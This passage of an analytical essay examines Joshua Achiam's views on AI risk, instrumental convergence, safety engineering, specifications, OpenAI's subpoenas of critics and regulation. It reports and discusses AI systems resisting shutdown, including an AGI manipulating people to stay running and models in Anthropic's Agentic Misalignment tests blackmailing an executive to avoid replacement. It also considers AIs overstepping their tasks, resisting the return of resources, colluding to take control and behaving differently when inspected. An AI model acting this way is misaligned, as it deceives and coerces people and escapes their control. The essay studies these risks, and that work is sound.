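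He also questioned why an AGI would kill anyone. An AGI trying to avoid being shut down could make people so happy that they would want to keep it running and be eager to help it. Achiam thought this was a more natural strategy than murder, and that safety researchers underestimated how often cooperation would serve an AI's purposes. He later added that people would willingly hand power to AI, so it would have little reason to fight them for resources.

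This is plausible for an AI that needs human help. But a much more powerful one might not need people, and keeping them happy would then only use up resources. And if an AI kept people content so that it could stay in control, the outcome would be close to what Achiam himself says some people would call an existential catastrophe.

Achiam also said in the thread that a culture of anxious speculation had shaped high estimates of doom, and that the community punished pushback. People who could have argued against the estimates did not have time to write the long, jargon-filled papers the community expected. He said outsiders noticed the bad reasoning and discounted everyone in AI safety, which made it harder to deal with real risks. He may have been right about the culture, but a group can discourage dissent and still be correct, so this is not evidence about AI.

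David Krueger (2022), an AI safety researcher, replied the next day that the thread made many good points that people working on existential risk seemed to underappreciate, but that he had "several significant disagreements".

### Is instrumental convergence inevitable?

Many arguments for AI catastrophe rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. An AI told to cure a disease and one told to make money would both do better with more computers, and neither could succeed if someone switched it off. On March 9, 2023, Achiam argued that people were treating this thesis as obvious when it needed investigation:

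1. Take any goal of the form "make X true". He called this a macrostate goal because it specifies a result and leaves the method open.
2. For every such goal one can write a narrower one, "make X true by means of Y", where Y is a particular series of actions. If Y does not include acquiring power, an agent with this goal has no reason to acquire any.
3. The space of possible goals therefore contains harmless goals as well as dangerous ones, and nobody knows how common each kind is.
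4. The dangerous goals might even have measure zero, which means that a goal picked at random would have a probability of zero of being one of them. In that case a slightly misaligned AI would almost surely be harmless.
5. So nobody should assume that dangerous subgoals are inevitable, especially when claims with huge consequences depend on it.

The second step is correct, but we can't infer much from it about how common harmless goals are, because Y could just as easily be a series of actions that includes seizing power. There is also no single natural way to pick a goal at random. The goals that matter are the ones people give to AI systems and the ones training actually produces.

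Mowshowitz made much the same point. He accepted that sufficiently strict instructions would remove the incentive to seek power, but found it absurd to suppose that essentially none of the goals people might plausibly want an AI to pursue are dangerous. He argued that people spend most of their lives on goals they have only because of other goals, and that someone who delegates a difficult task usually does not know the steps in advance, so the instruction has the form "make X true". He admitted that he could not prove convergence and supported continued testing, but said he would be astonished if it almost never appeared.

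Later experiments give him some support. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of trials, though nobody had asked them to protect themselves. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options and knew of no such case in real use, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary work. But it does show that an ordinary goal written in plain English can lead to self-preservation, which makes measure zero very hard to believe.

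*Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with Mowshowitz, discusses a failure outside such staged tests. An AI ran swarms of agents against a major website for days without checking whether this made sense. This is evidence of poor judgment, but not of a desire for power or survival.

Achiam was right that convergence is an empirical question. But if nobody knows how common dangerous goals are, it is hard to see how he could know that the danger is tiny.

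### The dispute over Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to make instrumental convergence influential, believes that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In March 2023 he proposed in *TIME* magazine that countries agree to stop large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. On March 29 Achiam wrote that Yudkowsky was "going to get AI researchers murdered at some point". He called the proposal a direct call for violence and said it was no longer appropriate to take Yudkowsky seriously. He also denied that Yudkowsky had founded the field of alignment, arguing that Yudkowsky did not work in it and that almost all his technical predictions had been wrong.

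Richard Ngo, then a colleague of Achiam's at OpenAI, replied that Achiam was misunderstanding how policy discussions work. Ngo argued that everyone who wants the police to arrest criminals supports the use of force in some sense, but that advocating a law or a treaty is not advocating violence. He added that Achiam was spreading the idea they both wanted to suppress, and asked him to stop. Achiam denied that he had misunderstood. He thought that telling people that AI researchers are going to kill their children, and that violence is acceptable to prevent it, goes beyond policy.

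Ngo was right that Yudkowsky had proposed action by governments, not individuals. But Mowshowitz went too far in defending the proposal when he said every treaty works by physical force. As a LessWrong commenter replied, states usually settle treaty violations in other ways. Yudkowsky had also clarified that he meant strikes on countries that had never signed, even if they had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. Another commenter cited the suppression of piracy as a precedent for using force against non-signatories, but nobody offered an example involving a nuclear power. So the proposal was extreme, though it was not a call to murder researchers. Ngo's distinction does not refute Achiam's separate fear that some reader might take it as one.

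The argument about Yudkowsky's predictions remained unresolved. Mowshowitz asked two AI models to assess them, and both leaned toward "mostly true". A commenter then gave one of the models the same prompt about Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, and got the same verdict.

### Did his view change?

Achiam came to expect AGI much sooner. In November 2022 he expected it within two decades, "with things getting weird soon", and guessed that about ten years of work remained. At OpenAI's forum in February 2026, he predicted that within a couple of years people would look back and say the AGI threshold had passed, perhaps without being able to say exactly when. He named remaining gaps, including learning from a small number of experiences and a long tail of tasks that people still did better. In his conversation with Jaffee that August, he suggested that society might already have crossed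 the threshold.

His view of how change happens seems to have changed much less. He still expected the biggest effects to arrive gradually, and at the forum he called the risks "quite substantial" without giving a probability. The dangers he discussed in 2026 were mostly AI hacking and conflicts between states. According to Buteau, he worried that governments might use AI to find secret software flaws and save them for a crisis, when a surprise attack could lead to miscalculation. This fits his earlier emphasis on people misusing AI.

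Some pessimists have moved toward his view. The Cognitive Revolution reports that the safety researcher known as Davidad has lowered his probability of doom from around 70% to under 5%, partly because he thinks training models on written principles makes them good. Mowshowitz objected that even a 95% chance of solving alignment leaves a 5% chance of failing, and that things could still go wrong after a success.

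Progress since 2022 has been faster than Achiam expected. In the November thread he guessed that models would become about ten times better at general tasks every two years. He did not say how to measure this, but his guess can be roughly compared with the METR task lengths he cited at the forum, which are measured by the hours a skilled person would need. He said there that these lengths were doubling every seven months, which is about elevenfold growth in two years and very close to his guess. METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026. That would mean roughly hundredfold growth in two years. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

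Those tasks are mostly in software, so the comparison may exaggerate progress in other fields. Even at the faster rate, a thousandfold increase would take about three years, which is not a hard takeoff. But that rate leaves much less time to notice and correct mistakes than Achiam was counting on when he called other people's timelines unrealistic.

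## What does he think would make AI safe?

Achiam thinks AI developers should work more like the engineers who build reactors and aircraft. Developers should list what could go wrong in each use, write down what the system must and must not do, and check that it complies. He later put more weight on the public's role in deciding which risks are acceptable, and on how an AI company treats its critics. Mowshowitz agrees that ordinary engineering practice is necessary but expects it to be far from enough.

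### Borrowing from other engineers

At the end of his 2021 dissertation, Achiam turned from algorithms to what he thought was missing from AI safety as a whole. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers share a vocabulary for danger. A loss is a harm that has happened, and a hazard is a condition likely to lead to a loss if nobody controls it. Risk combines the severity of an incident with its frequency. Safety requirements are the conditions a system must meet before engineers consider its risks controlled.

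Safety work in these fields also continues throughout a system's life. Engineers analyze hazards early, set requirements to address them, hold reviews before important decisions, and test whether the system meets its requirements. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, because parts that each work properly can still cause an accident together. Achiam described the resulting standards as rules "written in blood".

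In his experience, most AI safety researchers did not know these ideas. Some had concluded that the old methods probably would not apply because an AI's behavior is so hard to specify correctly. He thought the field would waste years reinventing them. Its papers contained many important ideas, but no roadmap for someone who had to make a real product safe. He wanted researchers to build shared "safety infrastructure" for each domain, including datasets, benchmarks and standard procedures for hazard analysis.

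His example was an AI that answers medical questions. He wrote that even the best constrained RL algorithm would not make its advice reliable unless someone had first assembled a standard collection of correct medical data and ways to measure the answers. He did not take the example further, but suppose the loss is that a patient takes two drugs that are dangerous together. One hazard is that the system recommends a drug without knowing what the patient already takes. The risk depends on how badly the combination harms people and how often patients ask such questions and follow the answers. A requirement might be that the system always asks about other medicines first. Doctors could then write test cases with known drug interactions, and the developers could hold back any new version that missed too many of them.

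A constrained RL algorithm could help with the last step by keeping the rate of missed interactions below a limit during training. But it needs the doctors' list to measure that rate, and it would do nothing about a hazard nobody had listed, such as a parent reading out an adult dose for a child.

On March 14, 2021, Achiam wrote on X that "we'll get there" if AI adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions. He called the wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made.

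In *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, Mowshowitz replied that standard practices would be much better than what AI companies were doing, and that some major laboratories fell short of even that. He thought someone with Achiam's beliefs was valuable at OpenAI. But he thought the threats from advanced AI were so much broader than those other engineers face that the practices would succeed on their own only if they led people to realize they had to stop.

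Mowshowitz has the stronger argument here. Many of the rules in older fields came from accidents that people survived and studied, and nobody could do that after an existential catastrophe. Nuclear engineers do plan for accidents that have never happened, but they understand the physics of a reactor far better than anyone understands a large neural network. Unlike a valve, a sufficiently capable AI might also behave differently because an inspector is watching. These problems are not a reason to skip hazard analysis, and Achiam's method seems clearly right for something like medical advice.

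Five years later, some of his colleagues proposed a practice of this kind. Adrien Ecoffet, a researcher at OpenAI, described it on an April 2026 panel with Achiam and Altman at OpenAI's forum. AI companies would report incidents and near misses, however minor, to a common database so that others could learn of the risk and how to reduce it. Ecoffet said the idea came partly from aviation. OpenAI had included it in a policy blueprint on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) released that morning.

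### If people hand AI power

On April 28, 2023, Achiam criticized safety researchers for concentrating on an AI that takes power by stealth or force. An AI "won't have to take what it is given freely", he wrote. He argued that companies want systems that can make increasingly complex decisions with little or no human oversight, so the market rewards whoever builds them. He therefore called a safety strategy that relies on AI never getting power, influence or resources "dead on arrival".

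He wanted researchers to assume that AI would have power and to make sure it used that power well in particular decisions. He thought general questions such as how to detect power-seeking were useless compared with detailed ones, such as how an AI can make financial decisions without risking enormous losses, what limits how much it spends on its own computing power and retraining, and what stops it from favoring one side in politics. In each domain, developers would have to collect data, model how people make the decisions, and, as in his constrained RL research, choose limits on outcomes that they could turn into training objectives.

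Mowshowitz agreed that once AI does a job better than people, any person, company or country that refuses to hand the job over will fall behind. But he thought the same pressure would defeat Achiam's solution, which seems to need separate systems with narrow, well-defined tasks. Customers want general agents that they can give a vague instruction, such as to improve their lives or make them money, and Mowshowitz did not see who would make everyone accept narrower ones.

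Achiam's later picture of the economy supports this objection. At the April 2026 panel, he looked forward to people starting businesses with a team of AIs that handles everything the owner has no expertise in. Such an owner would give general agents loosely defined tasks and be unable to check much of their work. Rules for particular decisions could still help. For example, a bank can cap how much any agent transfers, no matter who built the agent. But someone has to write such a rule for every institution the agents deal with, and a plan can be harmful even if every step is permitted.

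Achiam said one reason he put a low probability on existential risk from competition for resources was that people were so eager to collaborate. "There just isn't a competition", he wrote. His example was the entrepreneur Joshua Browder, who reported that he had given an AI agent built on GPT-4 access to his bank account, financial statements, credit report and email, and was $217.85 better off so far. Achiam still thought accidents and human evil could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

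Mowshowitz thought Browder's experiment showed how the competition would start. If everyone tells an agent to make money, the agents compete on their owners' behalf. If the agents all cooperate instead, he asked, how would that differ from their taking control together?

Achiam was probably thinking of cooperation between people and AI, so the second point may not apply to his argument, but the first is harder to avoid. His inference also covers only how an AI first gets resources. People who have handed over their savings or their power grid may later want them back, and an AI that needs them for its task would then have a reason to resist.

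### Writing it down

On December 31, 2022, Achiam complained that almost nobody in alignment was willing to "sit down and actually write a damn specification". He had an imaginary researcher call this the most important thing the field could do, even if it was slow and painful. On December 10, 2023, he was "bullish" because people had begun to talk about building one. He mentioned a short talk by the physicist Max Tegmark and Davidad's research agenda. Mowshowitz was glad that several people were trying, but could not see how their specifications would solve the problem.

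Achiam later helped develop a way to use written rules in training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), he and his co-authors wrote explicit rules for how a model should answer sensitive requests and had another language model grade the answers against them. The grades became part of the reward. To change the model's behavior, developers can edit a rule without asking people to label a large new set of examples. This makes a specification practical to use, although the grading model can still misapply it.

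By 2026 he was more interested in where specifications come from. At OpenAI's forum that February, he called for a public discussion of acceptable risk. He wanted this discussion to produce specifications everyone agrees on, which engineers would then build into the technology. He did not explain how a whole society could reach such an agreement, or what to do about those who refuse.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, partly meets what Achiam asked for in 2022. Anyone can read and criticize it, and it ranks whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. But it falls short of the detailed requirements for each domain that he had in mind, and OpenAI, not the public, decides what goes into it.

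### Which values?

Achiam thought alignment researchers had neglected the even more basic question of what human values are. In a July 2023 thread, he wished that people who wanted AI to share human values would put more effort into understanding the many points of view those values include. He said many of these people lived "highly out-of-distribution lives", borrowing a machine learning term for cases unlike those a model trained on, and held ideals that rejected much of what human values have to offer.

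He expected them to answer that they had to stop AI from killing everyone first and could worry about culture later. He called this the "ultimate cop out". By their own arguments, an AI that does not share human values will probably kill us all, so he did not see how they could solve the problem without understanding those values. He asked whether they were trying to protect the human body as it is now, or today's political beliefs, and, if they wanted to protect people's freedom to change those things, what made a change free enough. He argued that people's opinions depend heavily on what happens to influence them, so anyone who fears AI's influence needs a theory of which kinds of influence are legitimate. He thought many research agendas were vague because their authors could not answer such questions.

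Mowshowitz strongly disagreed. He argued that people either can or cannot make an AI reflect the values they choose, and that they can find out how to do it before choosing the values. The AI could then help them work out what they want. He also thought choosing too early was dangerous, because a well-meant but mistaken description of human values might become permanent and leave a future worth almost nothing. He was trying to keep people alive and in control so that they could decide later.

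He also denied that the field had ignored the subject. Yudkowsky had written at length about value about sixteen years earlier, and had proposed that an AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think, an idea called coherent extrapolated volition. Mowshowitz would accept this, but was not confident that it would preserve much of what he cares about.

He is right that much of alignment does not depend on the target. A researcher can test whether a model reliably follows a rule without knowing whether the rule is wise. But "people stay in control" is already a target, and it raises Achiam's question about influence. An AI that helps people discover their values will also change them, so someone has to decide in advance which ways of doing so are acceptable. That requires researchers to settle what counts as a free choice, though they can postpone most other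 questions about the good life.

### The subpoenas

Achiam also had views about how an AI company should use its power, and in October 2025 he applied them to his employer. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin received his subpoena from a sheriff's deputy one evening in August, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode had worked on SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. It had also filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

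Calvin published his account on October 10, after the governor signed the law. He said OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics. Achiam answered the same day in a personal capacity, as Goldman (2025) confirms in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* (2025) reproduces the full thread. Achiam wrote that the affair "doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He had lately been describing his job as something like a public advocate. He granted that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him with what was already public. He warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and that it could lose people's trust if it even seemed to be targeting the little guy.

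He compared the episode to the crisis he considered OpenAI's worst so far, which was over agreements that barred departing employees from criticizing the company and threatened their equity. He called Daniel Kokotajlo, who had exposed the agreements, "genuinely heroic", and said OpenAI had corrected that mistake quickly. He believed that people come to misuse power through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges, and he wrote the thread to challenge this one.

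Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a routine way to gather information and said Encode had joined the litigation by siding with Musk. The company wanted to know whether competitors were paying for Encode's work. He said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards.

Kwon also published the list of what OpenAI had asked for, which weakened his case. Several of the nine requests did concern Musk. Others were for the names of all Encode's funders and every document about OpenAI's governance, SB 53, or the bill's possible effect on the company. Kwon said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. But Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, pointed out that Encode was not a party to the case and had disclosed funding information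 in its brief. Page named three other groups that had received subpoenas without filing a brief. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, all critics of the company.

OpenAI had written to the governor about the bill, asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements. None of this proves that OpenAI's leaders meant to frighten anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that they might have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly, though he was not sure that would be better. Achiam's criticism holds whatever the motive, because he was objecting to how the company used its power.

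Achiam's objection did not keep him from helping Kwon present the finished restructuring to OpenAI's forum. Page wrote that the subpoenaed groups he knew of had all campaigned against the restructuring plan.

### Regulation and a pause

The thread is also one of Achiam's clearer statements on regulation. He wrote that OpenAI "can and should work on AI safety bills like SB53" and that whistleblower protections, which the bill included, are important. He chose not to give an opinion on the bill itself.

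At the April 2026 panel he said the response to AI could not all happen in private companies with "very minimal governance", and that government would be too slow to do all of it. He suggested new institutions, more accountable than a corporation and faster than a state, that could try out services such as social safety nets. He admitted he was "spitballing". He also wanted unions and workers to have a say in how employers use AI, especially for surveillance.

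Much of the rest of his program was about making society harder to damage. He hoped defenders could use AI to make cyberattacks too expensive to be worthwhile, and he thought people gave too little attention to biological threats to the food supply. That August, Achiam and Jaffee discussed what happens when AI finds software flaws faster than people can patch them. If that situation lasts, attacks will get cheaper, at least for a while.

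He has shown little sympathy for stopping AI development by force, and in 2023 he attacked Yudkowsky's proposal for an enforced international halt. His other views fit poorly even with a voluntary pause. In August 2022, and again in March 2024, he said there was no clear distinction between alignment research and research that makes AI more capable. If he is right, it would be difficult to pause one and continue the other. Mowshowitz agreed that most alignment work also makes AI more capable, but thought people could usually tell the two kinds of research apart. Achiam also told the April panel that the world should increase its computing power as much and as quickly as possible, so that nobody has to ration what AI can do for people. OpenAI, whose chief executive was sitting beside him, would profit from that increase.

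This differs greatly from his position in 2018, when he told Musk that a race to AGI was reckless. The two positions are compatible if more computing power does not speed up the race, but companies use computing power to train more capable models. His essay *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety* helps explain why he might accept the danger. Achiam mostly favors the gradual view there, which holds that things will probably go well if enough scientists come to care about safety and ethics. Even so, he warned that careless choices about how to introduce AI could do great harm and deny people much of its benefit.
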